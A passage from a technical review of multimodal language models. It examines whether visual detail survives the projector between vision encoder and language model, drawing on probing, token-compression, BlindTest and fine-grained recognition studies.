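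The best evidence that such gaps come from training is an experiment that varied how the projector was initialized. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (Gröger, Ouerghemi et al., 2026) compared the usual first stage of training, on 558,000 captions, with PORTAL, a method that computes a projector directly. PORTAL finds the directions in which CLIP's patch tokens and the language model's word embeddings each vary most, then maps the strongest direction of the first onto the strongest of the second, the second strongest onto the second strongest, and so on. It uses no captions, so it has no information about which visual feature goes with which word. All versions then went through the same second stage of instruction tuning. The table gives the average over 16 benchmarks, with a frozen CLIP encoder and a language model of one billion parameters.

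| Projector before instruction tuning | Linear | Two-layer MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 37.6 | 41.5 |
| Trained on captions | 39.9 | 41.6 |
| Computed by PORTAL | 44.7 | 44.2 |

The MLP does better than the linear projector with the first two starting points and slightly worse with the third. A better starting point wouldn't close the gap if a linear projector lost information or couldn't express what the language model needs, so the MLP seems mainly to make a good solution easier to find.

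With LLaVA-1.5's own language model, PORTAL averaged 47.4, compared with 48.0 for the projector trained on captions and 44.9 for random weights. A nearly arbitrary arrangement of the visual features therefore works almost as well as one learned from half a million captions, as long as the language model can adapt to it afterwards. Gröger and colleagues infer that the first stage only aligns the features coarsely with the language model's input. This also weakens the case for treating neighbour overlap as a sign of damage, because a language model that adapts so readily depends little on the original neighbours.

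Text in images may be an exception. The first training stage helped most on benchmarks that involve reading text or charts, and in the two cases where PORTAL fell clearly short, the gap was mostly on these benchmarks. Captions may teach the projector something about letter shapes that it doesn't learn from matching general statistics.

Other work also attributes most of the learning to the language model. *Vision-Flan* (2024) found that instruction tuning the language model with the projector frozen worked about as well as tuning both, while tuning the projector alone worked much worse. *BASIC* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared each vector leaving the projector with the embedding of every word in the language model's vocabulary. For some patches the closest word was sensible, such as "clock" or "white", but for many it was meaningless. In the language model's early layers, many of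 those vectors moved towards words that fit the picture. Those layers get image data only from the projector's output, so a meaningless match at the input doesn't show that the content was missing.

### Projectors that reduce the number of tokens

Developers compress the visual tokens mainly to save computation. *A Survey of Token Compression for Efficient Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that non-text tokens make up over 80% of the input in most reasoning tasks. Losing some of CLIP's features is a more serious possibility with compression than with LLaVA's MLP, and any loss depends on how the projector combines the patches.

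Averaging neighbouring patch tokens can destroy their order, as in the earlier example of the mug and the plate. Pixel-shuffle avoids this. *LaCo* (2025) describes it as joining the tokens in each r × r square into one vector r² times as long, which an MLP then shortens. The joining step loses no information. With LLaVA's dimensions and r = 2, each vector would have 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 numbers, which is the width the language model accepts, so 144 tokens could hold as many numbers as the original 576. 64 tokens could hold less than half as many.

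Lin and colleagues trained four kinds of projector with the same frozen CLIP encoder and the same data. One, the C-Abstractor, combines neighbouring patches with convolutions. Another, the Q-Former, uses learned vectors that attend to the whole image, as Idefics2's resampler does. They sorted the test questions into coarse perception (such as the type of scene), fine-grained perception (such as locating an object or reading text) and reasoning.

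| Projector at 336 pixels | Tokens | Coarse | Fine-grained | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer MLP | 576 | 75.4 | 66.4 | 59.8 |
| C-Abstractor | 144 | 74.1 | 63.1 | 59.4 |
| Average pooling | 144 | 74.5 | 59.4 | 58.6 |
| Q-Former | 144 | 68.0 | 54.1 | 57.3 |

Average pooling lowers scores by one point on coarse questions and seven on fine-grained ones, which is consistent with lost detail, but the fine-grained gap shrinks to 1.3 points at 448 pixels, where pooling reduces 1,024 tokens to 144. This makes a fixed loss from averaging unlikely. The Q-Former's low scores are more likely due to its training. Its training loss fell more slowly than the others', and Lin and colleagues point out that InstructBLIP trained its Q-Former on about a hundred times as many samples.

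Later comparisons differ in how much compression lowers scores. In *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs* (2026), LLaVA-1.5 with 576 tokens scored 78.5% on VQAv2, a general question-answering benchmark, and versions with 64 tokens scored between 72.6% and 74.6%. On POPE, which tests only whether models can tell if an object is present, pooling lowered the score by half a point.

*LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026) compared a pixel-shuffle projector with a resampler under matched conditions. The pixel-shuffle projector scored 3.3 to 6.7 points higher when both cut the tokens to a quarter. The gap narrowed with stronger compression and more training data, to 0.4 points at a sixteenth of the tokens and 16 million training samples. So at least part of the resampler's disadvantage came from too little training.

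A better design can eliminate the average loss in performance. *MS-Resampler* (2026) introduced a resampler that reached 100.4% of LLaVA-1.5's average score with 144 tokens and the same training data. Pixel-shuffle kept 92% to 97%, depending on how strongly it compressed. However, average scores on general benchmarks can stay high even when a rare detail is lost. No existing benchmark systematically compared the main compression methods, so *QMoP* (2026) proposed a dedicated one to measure what compression degrades.

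## Overlapping circles and crossing lines: probes before and after the projector

A reconstruction error averages over the whole picture, so it can be low even if the projector has erased the one detail needed to answer a question. A more direct check is to probe for that detail before and after the projector. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, did this with simple drawings, testing whether two circles overlap and how many times two lines cross. Their 2025 revision reports that linear probes got almost every drawing right both before and after the projector, while the full models were close to chance at counting line crossings. They concluded that the language models have access to the information but fail to decode it into correct answers.

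The probes show that the information reaches the language model. They are weaker evidence about why the model fails to use it, because they were trained on thousands of drawings of the same kind as those in the test.

### Seven tasks with simple shapes

The two properties come from BlindTest, a benchmark of seven tasks. A model has to count how many times two lines cross, say whether two circles overlap or touch, name the circled letter in a word, count interlocking circles or pentagons, count nested squares, count the rows and columns of a grid, and count the single-coloured paths between two stations on a small subway map. A program draws all the images, and the questions require almost no world knowledge.

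GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 58.07%, compared with 24% for random guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 77.84%. The paper compares these scores with an expected human score of 100%, which was not measured.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues at first suspected the visual side. In the abstract of their December 2024 conference version, they suggest that converting images into tokens causes the problem. They also suggest that the encoder may not extract what the question needs, because it processes the picture before the model processes the question. The probe results are evidence against both explanations, at least for circles and lines, because the probes recover the answer from features that the encoder computed without any question.

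### How the probes worked

In the line task, a blue line and a red line each pass through three points, at the left edge, middle and right edge of the picture. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the blue line's height minus the red line's height at those three positions. The lines cross in the left half if d₁ and d₂ have opposite signs, and in the right half if d₂ and d₃ do, so the number of crossings is 0, 1 or 2.

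In the circle task, two circles of equal size overlap by up to a quarter of their diameter, just touch, or lie up to half a diameter apart. In the smallest benchmark images, which are 384 pixels wide, the smallest circles are 55 pixels across and the narrowest gap is less than 3 pixels.

For the probes, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues generated 11,100 new circle images and 6,300 new line images. They trained on 8,880 circle images and 4,410 line images, kept 1,110 and 945 for the final test, and used the rest to choose the best version of each probe. They averaged each image's patch features into a single vector and fitted a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, to these vectors. They then did the same with the projector's output vectors.

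The probes were run on two small models: Microsoft's Phi-3.5-vision, which has 4.2 billion parameters and a CLIP encoder, and LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B, which uses SigLIP. Their projectors output only about 0.8 numbers for each number they receive, whereas LLaVA-1.5's projector outputs four, so the projectors in these two models could have lost information. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Task | Probe before projector | Probe after projector | Full model |
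|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 (CLIP) | Lines | 100 | 100 | 37.78 |
| Phi-3.5 (CLIP) | Circles | 100 | 100 | 83.63 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B (SigLIP) | Lines | 99.47 | 99.58 | 33.14 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B (SigLIP) | Circles | 99.82 | 99.73 | 73.21 |

The paper's discussion of these results swaps the encoders, attributing the scores just above 99% to CLIP and the perfect scores to SigLIP. The labelled scores in a shorter workshop version, *Vision language models fail to translate detailed visual features into words*, show that the full-model scores of 33.14% and 73.21% belong to LLaVA-OneVision. The workshop poster also gives LLaVA-OneVision's probe accuracies as 99.82% and 99.73%.

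For LLaVA-OneVision, the probe got 5 of the 945 line images wrong before the projector and 4 after it. It got 2 of the 1,110 circle images wrong before and 3 after. The projector changed each score by one image, which is no measurable loss.

These results don't transfer directly to the frozen CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5. *Hidden in plain sight* (2025) lists Phi-3-V, an earlier model in the same family as Phi-3.5, among those whose vision encoders were trained further for use in a multimodal model. Phi-3.5's encoder may therefore have learned to represent some details better than the original CLIP does.

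### What the full models' scores amount to

A random guess on the line task is right a third of the time, so LLaVA-OneVision's 33.14% is no better than chance and Phi-3.5's 37.78% is only slightly better.

The circle scores are much higher, but the benchmark's stated baseline of 50% is too low for them. The circles overlap in 240 of the 768 images and touch without overlapping in another 48. A model that always answered "no" would be right 68.75% of the time when asked whether they overlap and 62.5% of the time when asked whether they touch. Since the reported score averages the two questions, this model would score 65.6%. LLaVA-OneVision scores less than 8 points above that, and Phi-3.5 scores 18 points above it.

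So the gap between the probes and the full models is even larger than it appears from the raw percentages. But the full models answered questions about the original benchmark images, while the probes classified newly generated ones.

### Why averaging the patches did no harm

Averaging the patches discards their order, so the probe had less information than the language model does. This makes the probe's success more impressive and gives a clue to what the encoder computes.

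A linear probe couldn't count the crossings from the heights of the lines alone. If the height differences between the two lines at three points are (1, 1, 1) or (−1, −1, −1), the lines don't cross. If the differences are (1, −1, 1) or (−1, 1, −1), the lines cross twice. Both pairs have the same midpoint, (0, 0, 0). A linear classifier that assigns two points to the same class must also assign every point between them to that class, so it would have to classify (0, 0, 0) as both "none" and "two". The encoder must therefore supply something closer to the crossing count than the heights.

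A feature might respond to an X shape within a small part of the picture, so that its average over all the patches would rise with the number of crossings. Similarly, a gap between two circles could show up in the few patches where the circles come closest. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits the fact that averaging did so little harm, since answering either question requires knowing whether or how often a local pattern occurs, but not where.

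Tracing a coloured path across a subway map is a different problem because the answer depends on which segments connect over a long distance. An average of patch features may well not contain that information. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues write that the encoders hold enough information to solve BlindTest, but they probed only two of its seven tasks, which they describe as arguably the simplest.

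### Evidence from inside and outside the language model

The poster also reports probes on the language model in LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B, with accuracy of 97.11% after the first layer and 99.52% at the last. The information is therefore still present at the last layer, although a diagram in the paper shows it as lost in the language model.

Even at the last layer, the information may not be at the last token of the prompt, whose vector the model uses to predict its answer. A probe that averages over many positions can succeed because the image positions still carry the detail, even if little of it has reached the last token. Locating the failure would require probing the last token alone, then changing what it encodes about the circles to see whether the answer changes.

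Comparing language models of different sizes gives another kind of evidence. All versions of LLaVA-OneVision use the same type of SigLIP encoder, with about 400 million parameters, but their language models range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The table shows the versions trained on single images.

| Task | Chance | 0.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line crossings | 33.3 | 33.1 | 44.5 | 45.3 |
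| Two circles | 50.0 | 73.2 | 84.7 | 83.5 |
| Circled letter | 5.8 | 6.3 | 40.2 | 38.1 |
| Interlocking circles | 20.0 | 27.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Nested squares | 25.0 | 14.6 | 58.8 | 57.5 |
| Paths on a map | 33.3 | 26.1 | 55.0 | 48.1 |

When asked which letter was circled, the smallest model performed at chance, while the larger ones were right about 40% of the time. When Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues put spaces between the letters, the 72B model improved by 20 points or more and stayed far ahead of the 0.5B model. They infer that the language model plays a major part in identifying the letter.

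This is good evidence that the 0.5B model's scores understate what a SigLIP encoder can supply. But nearly all the improvement comes between 0.5B and 7B, and the 72B model is no better than the 7B, so a larger language model is evidently not enough. In the final versions, which were also trained on multiple images and video, the 72B model is better on some tasks, especially nested squares. The 0.5B model also does worse than chance on squares and paths, so it may be failing to follow the instructions as well as failing to read the images.

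The encoders in the 0.5B and 72B models, which the paper calls identical, have the same design. Their weights probably differ, because LLaVA-OneVision's training updates the encoder along with the rest of the model after an initial stage. This comparison is therefore less controlled than the one between CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, which share the same frozen encoder weights.

The 72B model is no better than the 7B model at counting interlocking circles. Both score exactly 20%, which a model would get by giving the same answer for every image, since each number of circles from five to nine appears equally often. When the circles did not overlap, the 72B model scored 72%.

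Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers show such a habit. When a picture contained more than five interlocking circles, it answered "5" 99.74% of the time (383 of 384). When the shapes were pentagons in the same arrangement, it answered "5" 10.94% of the time. This is probably because the Olympic logo has five interlocking circles and the model learned that association from its training data.

This habit hides any ability the model has to detect the number of circles, but it can't be the only problem, because Gemini got only 24.17% right on pentagons, where it had no such habit and chance was 20%. Gemini's encoder isn't public, so nobody outside Google can probe its features to see whether they distinguish six shapes from seven.

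When Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues moved the circles apart, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at counting them rose from 66% to 100%, and Claude 3 Sonnet's rose from 30% to 96%. Both models could therefore interpret the question and count to nine. Crowding the circles together made them harder to count, but the difficulty could arise in either the encoder or the language model.

### A trained probe against an untrained reader

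Whether the language model "has access" to the information depends on what access means. The vectors it receives contain the answer, but the probes may outperform it partly because they were trained on the task.

A probe's accuracy depends heavily on its training examples. When Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained a probe only on circles very close to the boundary between overlapping and separate, it was also perfect on circles further from that boundary. Training on the easier circles and testing on the harder ones gave much worse results. For the lines, accuracy fell by 24% when the probe was trained on narrow spacing and tested on wide, and by 39% when it was trained on wide and tested on narrow. The features contained the answer in every case, but a probe trained on slightly different drawings could still miss it. A language model that has not been trained on such drawings could fail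 for the same reason.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of training the full model on the task. They used a different model, Bunny, and between 10,000 and 100,000 images of two circles, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. Bunny's accuracy started at 17.1% on whether the circles overlapped and 11.7% on whether they touched, and it reached at most 36.8%. After training on 50,000 images, it sometimes produced no answer. The researchers took the near-zero training loss as a sign of overfitting and suggested that the task may have no simple solution.

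These numbers are too strange to support much of a conclusion. The starting scores are lower than the model would get by always saying "yes" or always saying "no", so many of its answers must have been either the reverse of the truth or unusable. The best score after training is about what the model would get by always saying "yes" (31% on overlapping and 37.5% on touching), and the model did improve on overlapping circles and fail on widely separated ones. Something probably went wrong in the training or testing, and the experiment doesn't show whether Phi-3.5 or LLaVA-OneVision could learn the task with a frozen encoder.

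Putting two solved examples in the prompt didn't help either. GPT-4o's accuracy on the circles fell from 72.69% to 68.00%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 91.66% to 77.93%. But two examples in a prompt are a poor substitute for training on several thousand, which would change the model's weights.

The probing study also lacks a control to show how hard the task is. The drawings contain two shapes on a plain background, so even an encoder with random weights might preserve enough for a linear probe to do well. If so, the high scores would be weak evidence of what CLIP or SigLIP had learned, though they would still rule out strict loss for these drawings.

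Probing studies of counting show a similar pattern. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) probed several models layer by layer, using 10,800 controlled synthetic images. Information about the number of objects appeared early in the vision encoders, and the differences between models arose mainly when the language model turned its representation into an answer. This extends the pattern to a task other than circles and lines, but the images are still synthetic, and the paper describes its probing evidence as correlational.

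### BlindTest scores since 2024

Newer models score much higher on BlindTest. Alibaba's Qwen team lists their results on the model card for Qwen3.5-27B. Among models from 2025, GPT-5-mini scored 75.8%, Qwen3-VL-235B 79.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 85.5%. Qwen3.5-27B scored 96.9%, and two other models in the series scored 96.7% and 97.0%. SemiAnalysis dates the first release in that series to February 2026.

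Qwen3.5 reasons at length before answering by default, but reasoning alone had not helped earlier models. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 72.75% and its "thinking" version 71.59%, while QVQ, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, scored almost 12 points below its ordinary counterpart. Qwen3.5's developers also trained it on images and text together from an early stage. They could easily have produced pictures similar to BlindTest's for training, because the code that draws the test images is public. The improvement doesn't show which of these changes mattered, or whether the encoder or the language model improved more.

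Models still fail many harder visual tests. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 522 tasks people can do intuitively, such as judging whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the conductor. The model scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them.

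## Dog breeds and bird species: detail that survives projection but not the answer

Probes are near-perfect on drawings of two circles on a plain background, but these are easy for an encoder, so the results don't show whether finer detail in photographs also gets through the projector. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues tested this in *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) with similar dog breeds and bird species. They trained linear probes on the outputs of the encoder, the projector and the language model, and compared the probes' accuracy with that of the model's written answers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a probe on the projector's output identified the dog's breed about nine times in ten, but the model named it correctly only one time in five. The most likely reason is that LLaVA's training rarely paired such pictures with the right names, and fine-tuning experiments from 2024 support this.

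### From the encoder to the written answer

The dog test uses 15 breeds from Stanford Dogs, and the bird test uses 15 species from CUB. Chandhok and colleagues tested counting and spatial relations with PaintSkills, a set of synthetic scenes that show either one to four objects to count or one object left of, right of, above or below another. They also included 15 everyday categories, such as cars and chairs, from Pascal VOC. Each probe took the average of an image's token vectors as input and learned from the task's own training images: 1,500 for dogs, 500 for birds and 21,600 for counting. LLaVA-1.5 had no such training and chose its answer from a list in the prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

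| Task | Chance | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Language-model probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 6.7 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| Dog breeds | 6.7 | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| Bird species | 6.7 | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.1 | 34.6 |
| Counting | 25.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Spatial relations | 25.0 | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

The projector lowers the probes' accuracy by 3 points on dogs and by 5 on birds, or about 20 of 400 test photographs. Accuracy on dogs then falls by 69 points between the projector's output and the written answer. The question format can't explain this drop, because the model gets 90% right when it chooses among 15 everyday categories in the same way. Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5, scored 11.6% on the dog questions without any picture, so the picture added only about 8 points.

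The probes were trained on the task, as they were with the circles and lines. CLIP had no such training when it matched each photograph to captions naming the classes, and it still got 84.0% of the dogs and 71.0% of the birds right. This reverses the results for telling left from right, where LLaVA-1.5 far outperformed CLIP with the same frozen encoder. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder does not cause the failures in fine-grained recognition, contrary to Tong and colleagues' explanation of the MMVP failures. That seems right for these 30 classes.

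As a check, they retrained the probes on randomly shuffled labels, this time using LLaVA-NeXT, the 2024 successor to LLaVA-1.5. Accuracy on dogs fell to between 4.7% and 6.1%, and on spatial relations to between 22.5% and 25.4%, which is about chance. They take this as evidence that the original probes read information already in the features. The control is weaker evidence than they suggest, because random labels follow no rule, so any classifier will score near chance on new pictures whatever its features contain. It does rule out uneven class sizes or a scoring error as the source of the high scores. (Oddly, the shuffled counting probe on the language model's output scored 9.0%, far below the 25% expected.) A probe on an encoder with random weights would have been more informative.

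### The breed at the end of the prompt

In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) found that much of the information needed to classify an image survives to the last layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The language-model probe's 25.9% on dogs, reported a year later for the same model, seems to show nearly the opposite, that the language model destroys the information. Zhang, Unell and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the model's last-layer outputs after it had processed a picture and the question "What type of object is in this photo?" On Flowers102, a set of 102 flower species, the probe scored 96.2% when it averaged over all the tokens and 94.5% when it used only the last token of the prompt, while LLaVA's written answers were right 5.9% of the time. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the last-token probe scored 76.9% and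 the written answers 22.8%.

The model predicts its answer from this last token, which the probes on circles and lines did not isolate. For flowers, the information clearly reached it. Zhang and colleagues also probed single positions along the sequence. Accuracy was 0.7%, or about chance, at the first position, which precedes the image. It was between 17% and 26% at positions 100 to 500, which hold image tokens, and 84.0%, 85.8% and 94.5% at the last three positions of the prompt. The later tokens seem to collect evidence about the species from many patches, although Zhang and colleagues leave the pattern as an open question.

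The two studies probably disagree because they averaged over different tokens. Chandhok and colleagues describe their features as the language model's output tokens. If these were the words of the answer, their vectors would mostly encode that answer, and a probe on them could do little better than the answer itself. The scores fit this explanation, since the language-model probe scores within 6 points of the written answer on every task in the table and the same on counting. The low probe score would then only reflect the wrong answer and wouldn't show where the information was lost.

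So the species is still available at the point where the model starts to answer, but the model often fails to get from that vector to the right name. A larger language model helps somewhat. On the dogs, LLaVA-NeXT's written answers were 31.0% correct with a 7-billion-parameter language model, 36.9% with 13 billion and 49.4% with 34 billion, while the projector probes stayed at about 87%. Going from 7 to 34 billion parameters closed about a third of the gap between the written answers and the probes.

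Chandhok and colleagues suspect that the training data causes the failure. Only 0.17% of the 665,000 samples in LLaVA's instruction set concern dog breeds, which is about 1,100 samples for all breeds. They also cite earlier work by Kim and Ji in which language models were good at fine-grained classification from text alone. The language model may therefore know what distinguishes a beagle from a basset without having learned which image features go with each word.

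### Why the probes do worse on spatial relations

On spatial relations, LLaVA-1.5's written answers were 63% correct, compared with 50% for probes on the encoder. Chandhok and colleagues infer that the encoder loses how the objects are arranged and that the language model makes up for part of the loss. The language model can't be doing this as they describe, because LLaVA-1.5 gets its picture only from the encoder's patch tokens, and prior knowledge doesn't explain the answers, since Vicuna scored only 25.6% without a picture. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 reached 74%, so by the data processing inequality the patch tokens must hold enough information for that score. The probes' 50% must therefore reflect a limit of the probes.

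The most obvious limit is that averaging the patches removes their order, as in the earlier example of the mug and the plate, while the language model still receives that order. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) therefore added a second kind of probe, which pools the patches by region to preserve a little of the layout.

A simplified case shows why the probes would then score about 50%. Suppose each object occupies one patch, and its token is the sum of a vector for the content (*d* for a dog, *c* for a cat) and a vector for the position (*l*, *r*, *u* and *b* for left, right, upper and bottom). The averages for three pictures are:

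- dog left of cat: ½[(*d* + *l*) + (*c* + *r*)]
- cat left of dog: ½[(*c* + *l*) + (*d* + *r*)]
- dog above cat: ½[(*d* + *u*) + (*c* + *b*)]

The first two are identical and the third is different. A probe on the average could tell a side-by-side arrangement from a vertical one but would have to guess which object was on which side, so it would get 50% of the four-way questions right. Across all eight models that Chandhok and colleagues tested, the probes on the encoder scored between 47.0% and 50.5%. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou found the same split between axis and direction with their pasted objects. Real patch tokens are more complicated than these sums, but the results are close to what the sums predict.

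The harm in this example comes more from separating each object from its position than from losing the order of the tokens. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) randomly shuffled the projected tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B before they entered the language model, and accuracy fell only slightly on four benchmarks. Many of the benchmark questions don't depend on layout, so this is weak evidence about left and right. But the result makes sense if each token carries its own position, because shuffling leaves *d* + *l* intact, while averaging mixes it with everything else. Cui and colleagues removed the spatial information from the image vectors themselves in newer models, and performance on spatial questions dropped significantly.

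The probes were also at a disadvantage because they received only the picture, while the model was also asked where the dog is relative to the cat. If the dog is on the left, the correct answer is "left" for a question about the dog and "right" for a question about the cat. Unless the scenes always make clear which object the label refers to, even a probe on all 576 tokens in their proper order could not exceed 50% accuracy. The published scores don't show how much of the probes' error comes from this problem and how much from the averaging. The design of *SpaRRTa* (2026), a benchmark of spatial relations for vision encoders, would avoid both problems. It includes probes that learn how much weight to give each patch, and it uses a separate probe for each set of three objects.

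Chandhok and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on training data. About 35% of LLaVA-1.5's instruction samples involve spatial arrangement, compared with 0.2% of the captions in LAION-2B. This may well explain how the language model learned to use positions, but not how its answers could contain more information than the features. The reversal also doesn't hold for every model. LLaVA-NeXT's written answers scored 37.6%, 12 points below its encoder probe. They suggest this is because spatial samples fell from 35% to 26% of the data, but that decline seems small for such a difference.

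### Fine-tuning with the missing names

If the model lacks only the link between features and names, training on labelled pictures should teach it that link without any change to the encoder. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2024 by fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on several labelled image datasets, using the labels as answers to the question "What type of object is in this photo?" In one version they trained only the projector, and in another they also adapted the language model with LoRA. The last row of the table shows a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features.

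| Model | ImageNet | Flowers | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, no fine-tuning | 22.8 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| Projector tuned | 85.7 | 97.6 | 90.4 |
| Projector and language model tuned | unstable | 97.9 | 90.7 |
| CLIP with a linear classifier | 85.2 | 98.6 | 91.5 |

Training only LLaVA-1.5's projector, about 21 million weights, raised its ImageNet accuracy from 22.8% to 85.7%, as good as a linear classifier on the same encoder's features. The frozen encoder therefore supplied nearly all the detail these tests need, and the frozen language model could already produce the names. When the language model was also trained on ImageNet, the loss spiked and never recovered, despite several changes of settings.

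How often a class name appears in the training data also predicts whether the original LLaVA-1.5 can name that class. Zhang and colleagues counted occurrences of each ImageNet class name in the data from both training stages. Accuracy was 82.7% on classes with more than 10,000 occurrences and 3.0% on classes with fewer than 10. The rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.76. The frequent classes don't seem to be easier to recognise, since CLIP's accuracy on the same classes had a correlation of −0.13 with these counts, and LLaVA's correlation disappeared after fine-tuning on ImageNet, where all classes are about equally frequent.

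Whether the training data includes the class name matters more than the form of the data. When trained on short GPT-4 captions that mentioned the class, LLaVA-1.5 reached 92.0% on flowers and 85.4% on cars, 5 to 6 points below its results with bare labels.

Better recognition also helped with questions that require knowledge about the object. Zhang and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions that can be answered only after identifying the object in the picture, such as where an animal comes from. LLaVA-1.5 scored 38.0% on them, and 49.8% after training on ImageNet together with its original instruction data. It scored 55.9% when the prompt gave the object's name, so the extra training closed about two thirds of the gap due to recognition. Training on ImageNet alone lowered the score to 30.6%, because the model lost some of its other abilities.

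### Tuning the projector or the language model

In another 2024 study, *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes*, Verma, Choi and colleagues found that intervening at the projector was much less effective. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on four kinds of images that differ from its training data to varying degrees. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Pictures | CLIP matching | LLaVA-1.5, untuned | Projector tuned | Projector and language model tuned |
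|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf diseases | 44.9 | 12.6 | 24.8 | 65.3 |
| Textures | 49.8 | 21.4 | 46.5 | 75.0 |
| Skin diseases | 24.0 | 6.7 | 34.0 | 54.6 |
| Disaster scenes | 47.2 | 56.8 | 71.5 | 85.5 |

Verma and colleagues found that tuning the projector and the language model together beat tuning the projector alone by 14 to 40 points, whereas Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference. The amount of training probably explains much of the disagreement. Verma and colleagues went through their images once, while Zhang and colleagues went through their flower and car images 50 times. For flowers, that means roughly 1,600 weight updates. At the same batch size, one pass over the 2,598 leaf photographs would give about 40. The gap is also largest on the leaf photographs, which are the smallest of the four collections. But leaf and skin diseases may need more from the language model than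 flowers do, and training the projector to convergence on them would show whether that is the case.

Verma and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the language model identifies the relevant visual attributes even when only the projector is trained. They trained a small network to classify the pictures from the average of the projector's output tokens, and scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and here gives every class equal weight. When only the projector was tuned, this network's F1 fell by 20% to 30%, though LLaVA's own answers improved. On textures, for example, the network's score fell from 0.640 to 0.474, while LLaVA's rose from 0.188 to 0.451.

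The scores after tuning both parts show that this network is a poor measure of what the projector passes on. LLaVA's answers then scored higher than the network's in all four domains, for example 0.745 against 0.621 on textures and 0.495 against 0.253 on skin diseases. Both relied on the same projector output, so it must have held class information that the network missed. Averaging may again be the cause, if tuning concentrates the evidence in a few tokens. The experiment does show that a projector can become more useful to its language model while a separate classifier becomes less accurate on its output.

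Even full tuning left some of the encoder's information unused. Another network that Verma and colleagues trained on CLIP's image embeddings identified 64.9% of the skin diseases correctly, 10 percentage points more than the tuned LLaVA, and also did better on leaves and textures.

### The stage at which models learn the names

More recent work suggests that models acquire most of this knowledge before instruction tuning. In *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026) changed LLaVA-1.5 one step at a time and measured its average accuracy on four recognition benchmarks (ImageNet, flowers, pets and food), with five options per question. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it, except the last, which is a separate model from Alibaba.

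| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 without the caption stage | 52.8 |
| Projector trained on captions first | 57.9 |
| Qwen2 in place of Vicuna | 63.0 |
| DFN, a larger CLIP-type encoder, in place of CLIP | 68.0 |
| Language model also trained on captions | 73.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87.9 |

CLIP's own matching scored 86.7% in this format, so the models in the first three rows used far less information than their encoder provided. The better encoder still added 5 points, but only because of the training that followed. When Ghosh and colleagues combined DFN with Vicuna and skipped the caption stage, the model scored 52.9%, about the same as with CLIP. After the caption stage, DFN was ahead by 3 points. Training the language model on the captions along with the projector added another 5 points, with the same frozen encoder and the same captions.

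Instruction data mattered less. Ghosh and colleagues took a version of Qwen2-VL that had not been instruction-tuned, trained it on LLaVA's instruction set and got 85.5%, only 2.4 points below the released model. The scarcity of dog breeds in that set is therefore not a major obstacle if the names appeared earlier in the model's training. Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of Qwen2-VL's remaining lead to its 1.4 trillion tokens of pretraining, compared with a few hundred million in their own experiments, but they lacked the computing power to test this.

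Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting MLLMs*, also credit more varied data, but they give more weight to the language model. In their tests with 26 options, LLaVA-1.5 identified 23.3% of CUB birds and Qwen2-VL 79.5%. They also had another model describe the objects without naming them, then asked the language models to pick the class from the description. The language models taken from better image classifiers also did better on this text-only task. Some of LLaVA-1.5's errors may therefore come from Vicuna's limited knowledge of what the classes look like, and even perfect image features would not correct those errors.

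### How much of the gap comes from scoring

Some of the gap also comes from how researchers score written answers. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it contained the exact label, which is why LLaVA-1.5 got 0.0% on cars, whose labels are long. When they instead ranked the class names by the model's probability for each, corrected for how likely the name was without the picture, accuracy rose to 48.8% on cars and from 22.8% to 47.6% on ImageNet. CLIP's matching scored 74.8% on ImageNet, so the change in scoring alone closed almost half of the gap there.

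*Blinded by Language*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, compared multimodal models with their own vision backbones on a wider range of tasks. The multimodal models trailed by 10 to 15 points on object recognition and did considerably better on counting and relations between objects. The paper attributes part of the recognition deficit to open-ended answers, which can fail because of formatting or misread instructions.

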